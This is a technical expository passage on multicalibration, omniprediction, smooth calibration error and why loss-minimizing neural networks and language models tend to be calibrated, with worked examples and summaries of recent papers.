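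Gopalan and colleagues amplify the error by taking k independent copies of the pair and looking at the set where the first bit of every pair is 1. This set is (5/4)^k times as common in R as in P, but the observed cases in it have an average MaxEnt weight of only (19/16)^k. With 14 pairs, the average weight is too low by more than a factor of two, and this factor grows without bound as pairs are added. Weights from a multicalibrated partition of the inputs avoid this problem because their average over the observed cases in a set is at least the set's true ratio, up to a small error.

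### One predictor for many losses

The repair lemma links multicalibration to a single loss. A multicalibrated predictor also does well on many other losses, which may seem to imply that minimizing any one of them is not enough to find such a predictor.

Suppose treating a person yields a benefit equal to their risk minus 0.35, so treatment is worth giving to anyone whose risk is above 35%. A clinic that trusts the predictions 0.3 and 0.7 treats people with a positive test, for an average benefit of 0.175 per person in the population. The rule "treat if a = 1 or g = 1" also treats group members with a negative test, whose risk is 40%, and raises the average benefit to 0.1875. The clinic cannot match this by choosing another threshold, because everyone with a negative test has the same prediction, and treating them all would lower the average benefit to 0.15.

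*Omnipredictors* names the predictors that avoid this kind of loss. The definition uses a benchmark class of functions c(x) that choose actions, and a family of losses that depend on the label and the action. A predictor f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, some function k of the prediction alone gives actions k(f(x)) whose expected loss is at most a small δ above that of the best benchmark function for that loss. The natural choice of k treats the prediction as the true probability, so k(p) = p for squared loss, and k rounds p to 0 or 1 for absolute error. Changing the loss doesn't require looking at the data again, so one risk score could guide decisions as different as advising a daily aspirin and recommending cardiac catheterization.

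The main theorem covers every loss that is convex in the action and changes by at most B per unit of action. Suppose that f predicts the average outcome in each of its level sets, and that its multicalibration error, summed over level sets with the benchmark functions as auditors, is at most α. Then f is an omnipredictor with δ = 2αB. For absolute error, where B = 1, a multicalibration error of 0.01 costs at most 0.02. The proof compares f with any benchmark function c in three steps:

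1. Within a level set, multicalibration makes c nearly uncorrelated with the label. The average of c is therefore nearly the same among cases with label 1 as among cases with label 0.
2. Because the loss is convex, replacing c by its average among cases with the same label and prediction cannot raise the expected loss. By the first step, these averages hardly depend on the label, so a single action per level set does almost as well. The difference is at most 2αB.
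3. For each level set, k chooses the best single action given the predicted probability. That probability is the level set's actual rate, so no other choice of one action per level set has a lower expected loss.

The guarantee extends to weighted sums of benchmark functions, with α multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. It also holds inside each group if the auditors include the product of each group indicator with each benchmark function, although the error is larger for smaller groups. It can fail for non-convex losses and for rules that apply a threshold to a benchmark function.

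Amit, Reingold and Rothblum (2025), in *Accuracy vs. Accuracy*, prove a similar guarantee for labels with many types. The guarantee requires calibration conditional on the whole predicted distribution, so the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of types. They also find that a low loss does not ensure that groups receive the right share of positive decisions. Suppose half the members of a group repaid their loans, and no learnable pattern separates them from the rest. Each member may have had a 50% chance of repaying, or half may have been certain to repay. A lender that requires a 95% chance of repayment should approve nobody in the first case and half the group in the second. Amit and colleagues show that, for non-trivial losses, efficient learning cannot in general give groups the share they would get under optimal decisions while also matching the loss of the best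 constant decision.

### What omniprediction rules out

The predictor in a class that minimizes one loss may be quite different from the one that minimizes another. In an example from *Omnipredictors*, x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.1 and 1 and the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best rule is to act when x₁ > x₂. If a false positive is four times as bad, the probability has to exceed 0.8, so the best rule is to act when x₁ > 4x₂. A fitted linear score varies along a single direction, and recalibration cannot change that direction, so thresholding the score cannot give both rules. No linear function can therefore be an omnipredictor here for the linear benchmark class.

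Minimizing a single loss over a class can still produce a multicalibrated predictor, even though such a predictor has to compete on all these losses. Błasiok and colleagues remark that it is tempting to conclude otherwise. The restriction is on the class rather than the loss, because a search class whose minimizer is multicalibrated must contain an omnipredictor for the benchmark functions used as auditors. Linear functions fail this requirement in the example, so the search class has to be sufficiently richer than the auditor class.

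Minimizing one loss can be enough, since f* minimizes squared loss over all functions and is an omnipredictor for every loss and every benchmark class. The training loss need not match the decision loss, because a proper training loss is used to estimate the probabilities, and the costs of a decision enter later, through k. Once the regression on a and g includes their product, minimizing squared loss gives the true probabilities, and the clinic can use them for a 35% threshold or any other.

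Błasiok and colleagues find that, for most network sizes, a class of neural networks can be rich enough for loss minimization to give multicalibration even if the class doesn't contain f*.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy

For many losses, omniprediction needs less than multicalibration. In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and colleagues define calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires a predictor to be calibrated over the whole population and multiaccurate for a class of auditors. It does not require calibration within each group.

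Their argument uses imaginary labels. Suppose we replace each real label y by a label ỹ that is 1 with probability f(x). For these labels f is the true conditional probability, so the actions k(f(x)) are at least as good as those of any benchmark function. It remains to check that the expected losses hardly change when we return to the real labels. Write ∂ℓ(t) for ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the difference that the label makes to the loss of action t. For a benchmark function c, the change in expected loss is

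E[ℓ(y, c(x))] − E[ℓ(ỹ, c(x))] = E[∂ℓ(c(x)) · (y − f(x))]

The change is small if f is multiaccurate for the auditor ∂ℓ(c(x)). For the actions k(f(x)), the auditor in the same formula depends only on the prediction, so calibration makes the change small.

The auditors we need therefore depend on the loss. The losses of linear and logistic regression have the form G(t) − yt, as in the last section, so ∂ℓ(t) = −t and the auditors are the benchmark functions with their signs reversed.

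| Losses | Benchmark class | Auditors needed for multiaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| G(t) − yt | Any | The benchmark functions |
| Any bounded loss | Yes-or-no rules | The rules and the constant 1 |
| Lipschitz losses, convex or not | Any | Indicators that a benchmark function lies in a narrow interval |
| Any bounded loss | Any | All bounded functions of each benchmark function |

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes this as a stronger version of the original theorem because it needs neither multicalibration nor convex losses. The advantage is less clear in the last two rows of the table, where the auditors can be much harder to learn than the benchmark class. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends the approach to real-valued labels, where calibration must hold for a family of statistics of the label, not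 just its average.

The minimizer in the two-feature example is calibrated, and it is multiaccurate for a, g and the constant 1. So however the clinic weighs unneeded treatment against missed treatment, it can do at least as well with its predictions as with the rule "treat if a = 1" or the rule "treat if g = 1". It did worse with them than with "treat if a = 1 or g = 1" because that rule's indicator has a correlation of 0.025 with the residual. Even the full guarantee for a and g does not prevent errors of 0.1 at both predicted values within the group. Strong performance across many losses is therefore poor evidence of calibration within groups.

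Gopalan and colleagues achieve calibrated multiaccuracy by alternating between a regression step that restores multiaccuracy and a step that recalibrates the predictions. Both steps reduce the squared distance to f*, so the process must end, and in the worst case it needs about as many calls to the underlying learner as multiaccuracy alone. Recalibrating a logistic regression once is not always enough. The usual recalibration methods produce an increasing function of one weighted sum of the features, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that on some data no predictor of that form is both calibrated and multiaccurate.

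## Testing a minimizer by adjusting its outputs

When auditors depend only on the prediction, multicalibration reduces to plain calibration, and a repair is a rule that turns old predictions into new ones. Anyone with a trained model and fresh labelled cases can therefore test the model's calibration by looking for a rule that lowers the loss on those cases. This also helps explain why some models are calibrated after training and others are not.

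### When no change to the output helps

Suppose we replace every prediction v by κ(v), where κ is any function from [0, 1] to [0, 1]. A loss is strictly proper if the true probability is the only prediction with the lowest expected loss, as is the case for squared loss and cross-entropy. In their paper on proper losses, Błasiok and colleagues prove that for any such loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no κ lowers its expected loss. The proof has two directions:

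- If f is calibrated, the label is 1 with probability v among the inputs with prediction v. Since the loss is proper, no other value does better than v on those inputs. Averaging over v shows that no κ lowers the loss.
- If f is not calibrated, let κ(v) be the actual rate among the inputs with prediction v. Wherever that rate differs from v, the loss falls, and elsewhere it stays the same.

Foster and Vohra proved a version for squared loss in 1998. With this loss, the best κ removes exactly the calibration part, which is 0.02 in the three-point example.

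With real data, this test is too strict. If every case gets a different prediction, some κ maps each prediction to that case's label and brings the sample loss to zero, even when the predictor is f*. We therefore need to restrict κ.

### The post-processing gap and smooth calibration error

A function η is 1-Lipschitz if |η(u) − η(v)| ≤ |u − v| for all u and v, so that its graph is never steeper than 45 degrees. Błasiok and colleagues allow only adjustments κ(v) = v + η(v) that stay within [0, 1] and have a 1-Lipschitz change η. The post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can save:

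gap(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] − min_κ E[(y − κ(f(x)))²]

Smooth calibration error uses the same kind of function as an auditor. It is the largest correlation with the residual over all 1-Lipschitz functions η with values between −1 and 1:

smCE(f) = max_η E[η(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]

The two quantities bound each other:

smCE(f)² ≤ gap(f) ≤ 2·smCE(f)

The lower bound follows from the repair lemma with η as the auditor. The bias β measured with η is at most 1 in size, so the change from v to v + βη(v) is still 1-Lipschitz, even after clipping. The gap is therefore at least β².

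For the upper bound, take any allowed adjustment v + η(v) and expand the square. The saving is

2·E[η(f(x))(y − f(x))] − E[η(f(x))²]

The first term is at most 2·smCE(f), and the second can only reduce the saving.

Neither bound can be improved in general. If the true probability is always 0.5 and the predictor always outputs 0.6, then smCE is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, which is exactly smCE squared. If instead half the inputs always have label 0 and get the prediction 0.4, and the other half always have label 1 and get 0.6, then smCE is 0.04 and the gap is 0.07. The ratio of the gap to smCE approaches 2 as the two predictions move closer together.

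We can also use the bounds to interpret a recalibration experiment. If a smooth correction lowers the squared loss on the population by 0.01, smCE is at least 0.005. If no smooth correction lowers it by more than 0.0001, smCE is at most 0.01.

We can also compute smCE directly by solving a linear program, given in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025). The program gives each case i, with prediction vᵢ and label yᵢ, a weight wᵢ between −1 and 1, and maximizes the average of wᵢ(yᵢ − vᵢ) subject to |wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ |vᵢ − vⱼ|. On n fresh cases, the result differs from the population value by an amount of order 1/√n.

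For cross-entropy, the adjustment has to act on the log-odds. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 and the predictor outputs nearly 0 and nearly 1. Its smCE is close to 0.05, but its cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large, and moving the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9 removes nearly all of the excess. Błasiok and colleagues limit this reduction by letting the adjustment change the log-odds by at most 4. They also use a matching version of smCE, whose auditors are functions of the log-odds with slope at most 1/4, and for this version they obtain 2·smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 4·smCE. This version is never smaller than the ordinary smCE, so a small gap in cross-entropy also guarantees a small ordinary smCE.

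### Why smooth error can be much smaller than ECE

In the three-point example, the correction that reaches the true probabilities is +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. Neighbouring predictions are 0.3 apart and so are their corrections, so the correction is exactly 1-Lipschitz. The gap is therefore the full 0.02. The smCE is also 0.02, although the expected calibration error is 0.133. The difference lies in the weights that each measure may give to the residuals:

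| Prediction | Average residual | Weight in smCE | Weight in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.15 | +1 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.15 | −1 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.15 | +1 |

In ECE, the weight can switch from +1 to −1 between any two predictions, so every error counts in full. In smCE, the weights at 0 and 0.3 can differ by at most 0.3, so errors of opposite sign at nearby predictions partly cancel.

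*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an extreme example of this. A forecaster predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, and it never rains on them. On the other days the forecast is 49.99%, and it always rains. The ECE is 0.5001. But a constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated and differs from these forecasts by only 0.0001, and smCE is about as small. Rounding the forecasts to the nearest percent would reduce ECE from about 0.5 to zero but hardly change smCE. Gopalan and Hu value smooth calibration for this stability.

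However, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% would be wrong every day, so a small smCE doesn't make forecasts safe to act on. Hartline and colleagues repair such forecasts by adding random noise. If a predictor is within an average distance ε of a calibrated one, suitable noise reduces its ECE to the order of √ε. With noise, the umbrella owner would be right about half the time, which is the best they could do with the constant forecast.

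Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that the problem affects proper losses generally. For predictors with arbitrarily small smCE, they construct a bounded proper loss on which the predictor's expected loss is 1 while some function of its output has an expected loss of 0. That loss has to jump as the prediction changes. For losses that change gradually, however, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that smCE closely tracks how much smooth adjustments to the predictions can reduce the loss.

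smCE can also understate the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor. It is within a factor of 2 of the "lower distance to calibration", which is the average distance to the nearest calibrated predictor if we can choose any inputs consistent with the observed predictions and labels. The actual inputs may not allow such a close match. In the three-point example, every calibrated predictor of x is at least 0.133 away, which is nearly the square root of smCE. As Gopalan and colleagues explain, no method that uses only predictions and labels can determine the actual distance much more precisely than this. ECE on reasonably large bins is therefore a useful second check for a model whose scores are thresholded to make decisions.

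### Which classes pass the test

A class passes if it contains every allowed adjustment of each of its members. As with repairs that stay in the class, the minimizer then has a gap of zero. Likewise, any predictor in the class whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest has a gap of at most ε and an smCE of at most √ε.

Decision trees meet this condition even for arbitrary κ. A tree sends each input to a leaf and outputs the leaf's value, so applying κ only changes the leaf values. A tree that minimizes a proper loss is therefore calibrated. So is any tree whose loss can't be reduced by changing its leaf values, even if another tree has a lower loss.

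Linear and logistic regression do not meet the condition, because a curved function of a + bx is generally not another straight line, and a curved function of the log-odds is generally not another weighted sum of the features. This is why the least-squares line in the three-point example has a gap of 0.02.

A penalty on complexity need not spoil the guarantee. Błasiok and colleagues consider minimizing the squared loss plus λμ(f), where μ measures size, such as the number of layers in a network. Suppose that adjusting a predictor's output adds at most 1 to its size and gives another member of the class. Writing L for the expected squared loss, the minimizer f satisfies

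L(f) + λμ(f) ≤ L(κ(f)) + λμ(κ(f)) ≤ L(κ(f)) + λμ(f) + λ

Subtracting λμ(f) from both ends shows that no adjustment lowers the loss by more than λ. The gap is therefore at most λ, and smCE is at most √λ. For example, λ = 0.0001 gives an smCE of at most 0.01. A similar size penalty can give multicalibration if the class is rich enough.

They also describe a procedure without a penalty. It finds the best model of size s and the best of size s + b, where b is the most that an adjustment can add to a model's size. If the larger model lowers the squared loss by no more than α, the procedure keeps the smaller one. Otherwise, it increases s by b and repeats. The squared loss cannot fall by more than 1 in total, so the procedure stops within about 1/α rounds, with a gap of at most α between the two models' losses. However, it assumes we can find the best model of each size, which nobody can guarantee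 for neural networks.

The L2 penalty in most software measures the size of the weights instead. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, bound smCE on the training data by √(λ + e), where e is how far training ends above the minimum. They assume that the class contains all smooth adjustments of its members and that no member has a norm above 1. These conditions conflict, because doubling every prediction is a 1-Lipschitz change that also doubles the norm. The bound is therefore better read as a sign that smCE depends on how much an adjustment raises the penalty.

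Kernel methods are a family of flexible regression models, and only some of them contain their own adjustments. The class built from the Laplace kernel does with a single input but not with several, and the class built from the Gaussian kernel never does. For these other cases, a bound that does not need the property still holds, but it shrinks more slowly as the sample grows.

In the experiments on synthetic data, kernel ridge regression has the lowest smCE at an intermediate penalty λ, since a small penalty lets the model overfit and a large one stops it from fitting the pattern. With kernel logistic regression, smCE falls again when λ becomes extremely large, because the model then predicts the overall rate for everyone. This prediction is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between individuals, so a low smCE should be read together with the loss.

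### Why large networks are often calibrated

A neural network needs only a few extra layers to apply a smooth function to its own output. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why many modern networks are calibrated even though they are far from f*. If a simple adjustment could lower the loss noticeably, the developers of a leading model would probably have found it already by using a larger network or training longer. They stress that this explanation is heuristic, since no one has proved that gradient descent finds these adjustments on realistic data.

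Image classifiers from around 2017 were large and minimized cross-entropy, but they were often badly overconfident. To explain this, Błasiok and colleagues point to the difference between training loss and test loss. Those classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, multiplying its log-odds by a factor above 1 always lowers the training loss, so training pushes the predictions towards 0 and 1. Some of these confident predictions are wrong on new cases, and shrinking the log-odds would lower the test loss. Adjusting the networks' outputs could reduce the loss very little on the training data but substantially on the population, and calibration depends on the population.

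On very large datasets, training loss and test loss stay close, so if no simple adjustment to a model's outputs lowers its training loss, none will lower its test loss by much. Futami and Nitanda prove a similar result for smooth calibration error (smCE), bounding its population value by its training value plus a term that grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks with the sample size. Their analysis covers boosted trees, kernel boosting and two-layer networks. For boosted trees, the training term falls as rounds are added, but complexity must be limited for the whole bound to fall too.

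Testing a trained model therefore means fitting the adjustment on one set of held-out cases and measuring the reduction in loss on another. The overconfident image classifiers would have passed the test if it had been run on their training data.

### Evidence from language models

Language models are a good test of this explanation because developers first train them to predict text with cross-entropy, which produces a base model, and then often train them further with other objectives.

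*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives a short argument for why base models should be roughly calibrated. The argument considers all texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, multiplies their probabilities by s, and rescales the whole distribution to sum to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s is the model's total probability for these texts minus their true total probability. If the two totals differ, a small change in s lowers the loss. A model that can express this change and has reached a local minimum must therefore give these texts the correct total probability. This is a much weaker property than a small ECE, because it concerns only one threshold.

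Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested the idea on whole answers. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if its confidence matches how often the most common answer is right, so that on questions where that answer's share is 70%, it is right 70% of the time.

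They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule that adjusts the probability of the most common answer based on that answer's share can reduce the cross-entropy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so to apply such a rule it would need to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. They therefore expected calibration in base models that answer directly, but not after reinforcement learning, which does not minimize cross-entropy, or when a model reasons step by step and cannot predict its answer in advance.

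More than 650 evaluations largely confirmed this. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

| Model and type of answer | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Base model, direct answer | Well calibrated at all sizes |
| Model with further training, any type of answer | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Base model, step-by-step reasoning on mathematics | Underconfident |

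The underconfidence arose because the most common answer to a school mathematics problem was almost always right, but its share of the 50 answers was well below 100%.

In a further experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a base model's answers from the question alone. The base models for which this was easy were also better calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the comparison of model types, but it covers only one model family and one dataset. Several steps in the argument from "easy to learn" to "already learned in training" are also unproved.

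### What further training does to calibration

Rewarding correct answers pushes a model toward overconfidence. Suppose that, for some kind of question, one answer is right 70% of the time and the alternative 30%, and the model gives the first answer with probability q. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The model then always gives the first answer, though it is right only 70% of the time. Minimizing absolute error pushes predictions to the extremes in the same way.

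Common benchmarks reinforce this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting uncertainty. Reinforcement learning may also reward confidence directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), further training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

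It is less clear how much of the harm comes from the change of loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and one fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example responses were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This fits the theory, but the last step changed the data as well as the loss, and the comparison covers only one model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* attributes the loss of calibration to fine-tuning on examples as well as to reinforcement learning. The two accounts are compatible, since minimizing cross-entropy on example conversations gives reason to expect calibration only on similar conversations, not on trivia questions.

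The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant chosen on held-out data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as often a strong baseline for language models, but proposes optimizing calibration during fine-tuning instead. When temperature scaling lowers the held-out cross-entropy, the model has failed the test, because applying a simple function to its output improved it.

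### Why passing the test is not enough for groups

Adjusting a predictor's output gives all inputs with the same prediction the same new prediction. The minimizer in the two-feature example is calibrated, so its gap and its smCE are both zero despite its errors within the group. Raising 0.3 to 0.4 would correct the prediction for group members who test negative, but would make it 0.2 too high for everyone else who tests negative. This predictor is also a decision tree with a single split, so relabelling its leaves cannot help.

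The language-model results have the same limitation. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on each of four datasets, which is some evidence about four large groups of questions. But a model could be overconfident about one country's history and underconfident about another's and still be calibrated on trivia as a whole.

To detect such errors, the adjustment must also depend on x, as the repairs for multicalibration do. For cross-entropy, the repair lemma guarantees that a repair reduces the loss by at least 2M², where M is the largest bias that any auditor detects. Błasiok and colleagues also show that adding a multiple of an auditor to the log-odds, with a multiplier between −4 and 4, reduces the loss by at most 4M. These adjustments use both the original input and the model's prediction, so a layer that receives only the final output cannot compute them.

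## Choosing a class rich enough to absorb its own repairs

A loss minimizer is calibrated within groups if its class contains the repairs that would correct it on those groups. A class meets this condition if it contains the true probabilities, or something very close to them, but few practical classes contain either. A class of neural networks can meet the condition without containing anything so accurate, because repairing a network gives another network that is only slightly larger.

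### Classes that come close to the true probabilities

The repair lemma already implied that no auditor can find a bias above the square root of the excess loss. A direct argument gives a slightly sharper bound. At a given x, the prediction and the auditor's value are fixed and the label averages to f*(x), so

E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))] = E[c(x, f(x)) · (f*(x) − f(x))]

The auditor's values lie between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side is at most the average distance between f and f*. That average is at most the square root of the average squared distance. The average squared distance here is the excess loss, so the earlier bound follows.

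The hospital's score has an excess loss of 0.012, so no auditor can find a bias above 0.11. An auditor that equals 1 where the score is too low and −1 where it is too high finds a bias equal to the score's average distance from the true probabilities, which is 0.08.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a version for single groups. At each prediction, they take the gap between the prediction and the group's actual rate, and average these gaps over the group's members. For squared loss and a group that makes up a share p of the population, this average is at most

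2 · √(excess loss / p)

With an excess loss of 0.001, the bound is 0.2 for a group of 10% and 0.63 for a group of 1%, which is too loose to be useful. The argument above gives the bound without the factor of 2, which the theorem includes so that it also covers a related measure. But the square root can't be removed. Liu and colleagues construct problems in which the predictor with the lowest loss on n cases has an excess loss of order 1/n but a calibration error across groups of order 1/√n. No other learning algorithm does substantially better on these problems.

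They measure the excess against a predictor that knows each person's group as well as x. For squared loss, it has three parts:

- how far the trained model's loss is above the lowest in its class
- how far the lowest loss in the class is above that of f*
- how much the true risk varies between groups among people with the same x, which is zero if x reveals the group

More data shrinks only the first part of the bound. The whole bound is small only if the class contains a predictor close to f*, which is a strong assumption. A patient's chance of returning to hospital may depend on details of their illness and home life that no logistic regression or moderately sized network captures. We also can't check the assumption from the loss alone. Błasiok and colleagues mention this case only briefly because they do not expect the assumption to hold for the classes people train.

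Closeness to f* is not necessary either. In the parity example, the constant prediction 1/2 is perfectly multicalibrated for simple groups, even though its excess loss is 0.25, the largest a constant 1/2 can have. A small excess loss protects against every auditor, including ones too complex for anyone to use. If we only need protection against simple auditors, a weaker condition on the class is enough.

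### A theorem for neural networks

Each node in a ReLU network computes max(0, s), where s is a constant plus a weighted sum of inputs and earlier nodes. For each size n, the predictor class consists of all such networks with n nodes and outputs between 0 and 1. The auditors are networks with k nodes that take both x and the prediction as inputs and have outputs between −1 and 1.

In their paper on neural networks, Błasiok and colleagues consider any distribution of cases, any k and any α > 0. They prove that for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, every n-node network whose expected squared loss is within ε of the lowest for its size is multicalibrated against all k-node auditors, with γ = √(α + ε). The theorem makes no assumption about the true probabilities f*, so it holds even when the best n-node network is far from them.

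An auditor with only five nodes can pick out older diabetic patients with scores near 0.2. Four nodes compute a function of the score that equals 1 between 0.15 and 0.25 and drops to 0 just outside that range. The fifth adds this function to the two 0/1 indicators for age and diabetes, subtracts 2, and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is 1 only if the patient is in both groups and the score is in the range. On the hospital's score, this auditor finds a bias of 0.02. We could add more yes-or-no conditions without adding nodes.

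The proof starts with closure under repair. Suppose an auditor c with k nodes finds a bias β in a network f with n nodes, and write z for f(x) + βc(x, f(x)). The repair step clips z to [0, 1], which takes two more nodes:

clip(z) = max(0, z − max(0, z − 1))

The repaired predictor is therefore a network with n + k + 2 nodes. It uses n nodes to compute f(x), k to compute the auditor from x and f(x), and 2 to clip the result.

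Now let OPT(n) be the lowest expected loss of any n-node network. By the repair lemma, the repaired network's loss is lower than f's by at least β², and it cannot be below OPT(n + k + 2). Since f's loss is at most OPT(n) + ε, it follows that

β² ≤ OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2) + ε

This inequality holds at every size, so a minimizer can have a large bias only if k + 2 extra nodes would substantially lower the best possible loss.

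The last step is to count the bad sizes, meaning those n for which OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2) is more than α. OPT lies between 0 and 1, and it never rises with n because extra nodes can pass values along. Suppose k = 10 and look at every twelfth size, such as 3, 15, 27, .... The drops that start at these sizes do not overlap, so they add up to at most 1, and at most 1/α of them can exceed α. There are k + 2 such sequences, one for each starting point, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes are bad. At all the remaining sizes, β² is at most α + ε for every auditor.

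In the earlier example with a test result a and a group g, a network with one node does no better than linear regression, with a loss of 0.21. With two nodes, the class contains the true probabilities. The first node computes max(0, a + g − 1), which equals the product ag, and the output node computes 0.2 + 0.6a + 0.2g − 0.4ag. The loss falls to 0.20, the lowest possible. Because the second node lowers the loss by 0.01, the inequality limits the bias at size 1 to √0.01 = 0.1, which equals the bias we found with the auditor covering the whole population. From size 2 onwards, the minimizer is multicalibrated against every auditor.

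### How many sizes can be bad

If training reaches the exact minimum, so that ε = 0, the theorem gives these limits:

| Multicalibration error γ | α | Most bad sizes, k = 10 | Most bad sizes, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,200 | 10,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 4,800 | 40,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 120,000 | 1,020,000 |

If someone picks a network size at random between 1 and 1,000,000 nodes, the chance that the size is bad for 10-node auditors is at most 0.12% at an error of 0.1, and at most 12% at an error of 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues consider this a reasonable way to read the theorem, because a network's exact size usually depends a good deal on chance.

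The limits are much weaker if we want to protect small groups, which requires a much smaller γ. At γ = 0.0001, the value used earlier for slices that hold 0.2% of the population, α is 0.00000001 and as many as 1.2 billion sizes could be bad for 10-node auditors. The theorem guarantees nothing at this γ for a network with a few million nodes, because every size up to that one could be bad.

These are worst cases, and the same counting often gives a lower number. A single node can output the overall rate, and the squared loss of that constant prediction is at most 0.25. OPT can therefore fall by at most 0.25 from size 1 onwards, which lowers the limit from 1,200 bad sizes to 300. When outcomes are noisy, OPT can fall by even less. In the hospital's data, the constant prediction has a loss of 0.24, of which 0.188 is irreducible if the rates in the table are the true probabilities. OPT can then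 fall by at most 0.052, so at most 60 sizes from 1 upwards are bad for an error of 0.1.

### A price on size removes the bad sizes

Instead of fixing n in advance, we can let training choose it and charge for each node. Błasiok and colleagues minimize

L(f) + α · n/(k + 2)

over all sizes n and all networks f of that size, where L is the expected squared loss. If the result is within ε of the lowest value, it is multicalibrated with γ = √(α + ε), with no exceptions.

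The reasoning is the same as for the size penalty in the previous section. A repair adds k + 2 nodes, which increases the penalty by α, so it cannot lower the loss by more than α + ε. By the repair lemma, β² is then at most α + ε.

The penalty per node also limits the size of the network. The constant prediction 0 needs no nodes and has a loss of at most 1, so it beats any network with more than (k + 2)/α nodes, whose penalty alone exceeds 1. For 10-node auditors and an error of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0008 per node and the network never needs more than 1,200 nodes. For an error of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.000008 per node and the limit is 120,000 nodes.

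Błasiok and colleagues justify such a penalty on economic grounds, since larger models cost more to run. A company that weighs accuracy against running costs is already minimizing something of this form. But the penalty has to count nodes. The argument does not apply to the usual penalty on squared weights, because a repair doesn't add a fixed amount to it. Training also has to find nearly the best network across all sizes, which is harder than finding it for one size.

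### Cross-entropy and other proper losses

Most classifiers minimize cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so we cannot count drops within a range from 0 to 1. Błasiok and colleagues instead start from the constant prediction 1/2, whose cross-entropy is ln 2, about 0.69. Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so the best loss can fall by at most ln 2 in total. The repair acts on the log-odds, which do not need clipping, so it adds only k + 1 nodes.

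For cross-entropy, the auditors take the log-odds as input instead of the prediction. There are at most (k + 1) · ln 2/α bad sizes, and at every other size the error is at most √((α + ε)/2). For auditors with k = 10 nodes and an error bound of 0.1, α is 0.02 and there are at most 381 bad sizes.

This is fewer than the 1,200 for squared loss, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy produces better calibrated networks. Most of the difference comes from the starting point, since squared loss also has only about 300 bad sizes when we count from a constant prediction. The theorem also covers other proper losses, as long as the prediction doesn't change too fast with the quantity that replaces the log-odds and some constant prediction is never worse than the alternatives by more than a fixed amount.

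### Closure is all the proof needs

The only property of networks that the proof uses is that a repair adds a fixed amount to their size. Błasiok and colleagues state the theorem for any growing sequence of classes with this property. If repairing a member of class n always gives a member of class n + k, at most k/α classes are bad.

Decision trees are another example if we measure them by depth. A tree makes the same prediction throughout a leaf, so we can repair it by attaching the auditor's tree to each leaf, which adds the auditor's depth to the original tree's. For auditors of depth 3 and an error of 0.1, the bound allows up to 300 bad depths, and no practical tree is that deep. The underlying inequality still implies that if the best tree of depth 6 has nearly as low a loss as the best tree of depth 9, the depth-6 tree is nearly multicalibrated against all auditors of depth 3.

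The auditors can even be larger than the predictor. Suppose the network sizes start at 10 nodes and each is roughly the square of the one before, and the auditors at each size have as many nodes as the difference between that size and the next. At most 100 of these steps can lower the best loss by more than 0.01. So at one of the first 101 sizes, the minimizer must be multicalibrated, with an error of 0.1, against auditors about the square of its own size.

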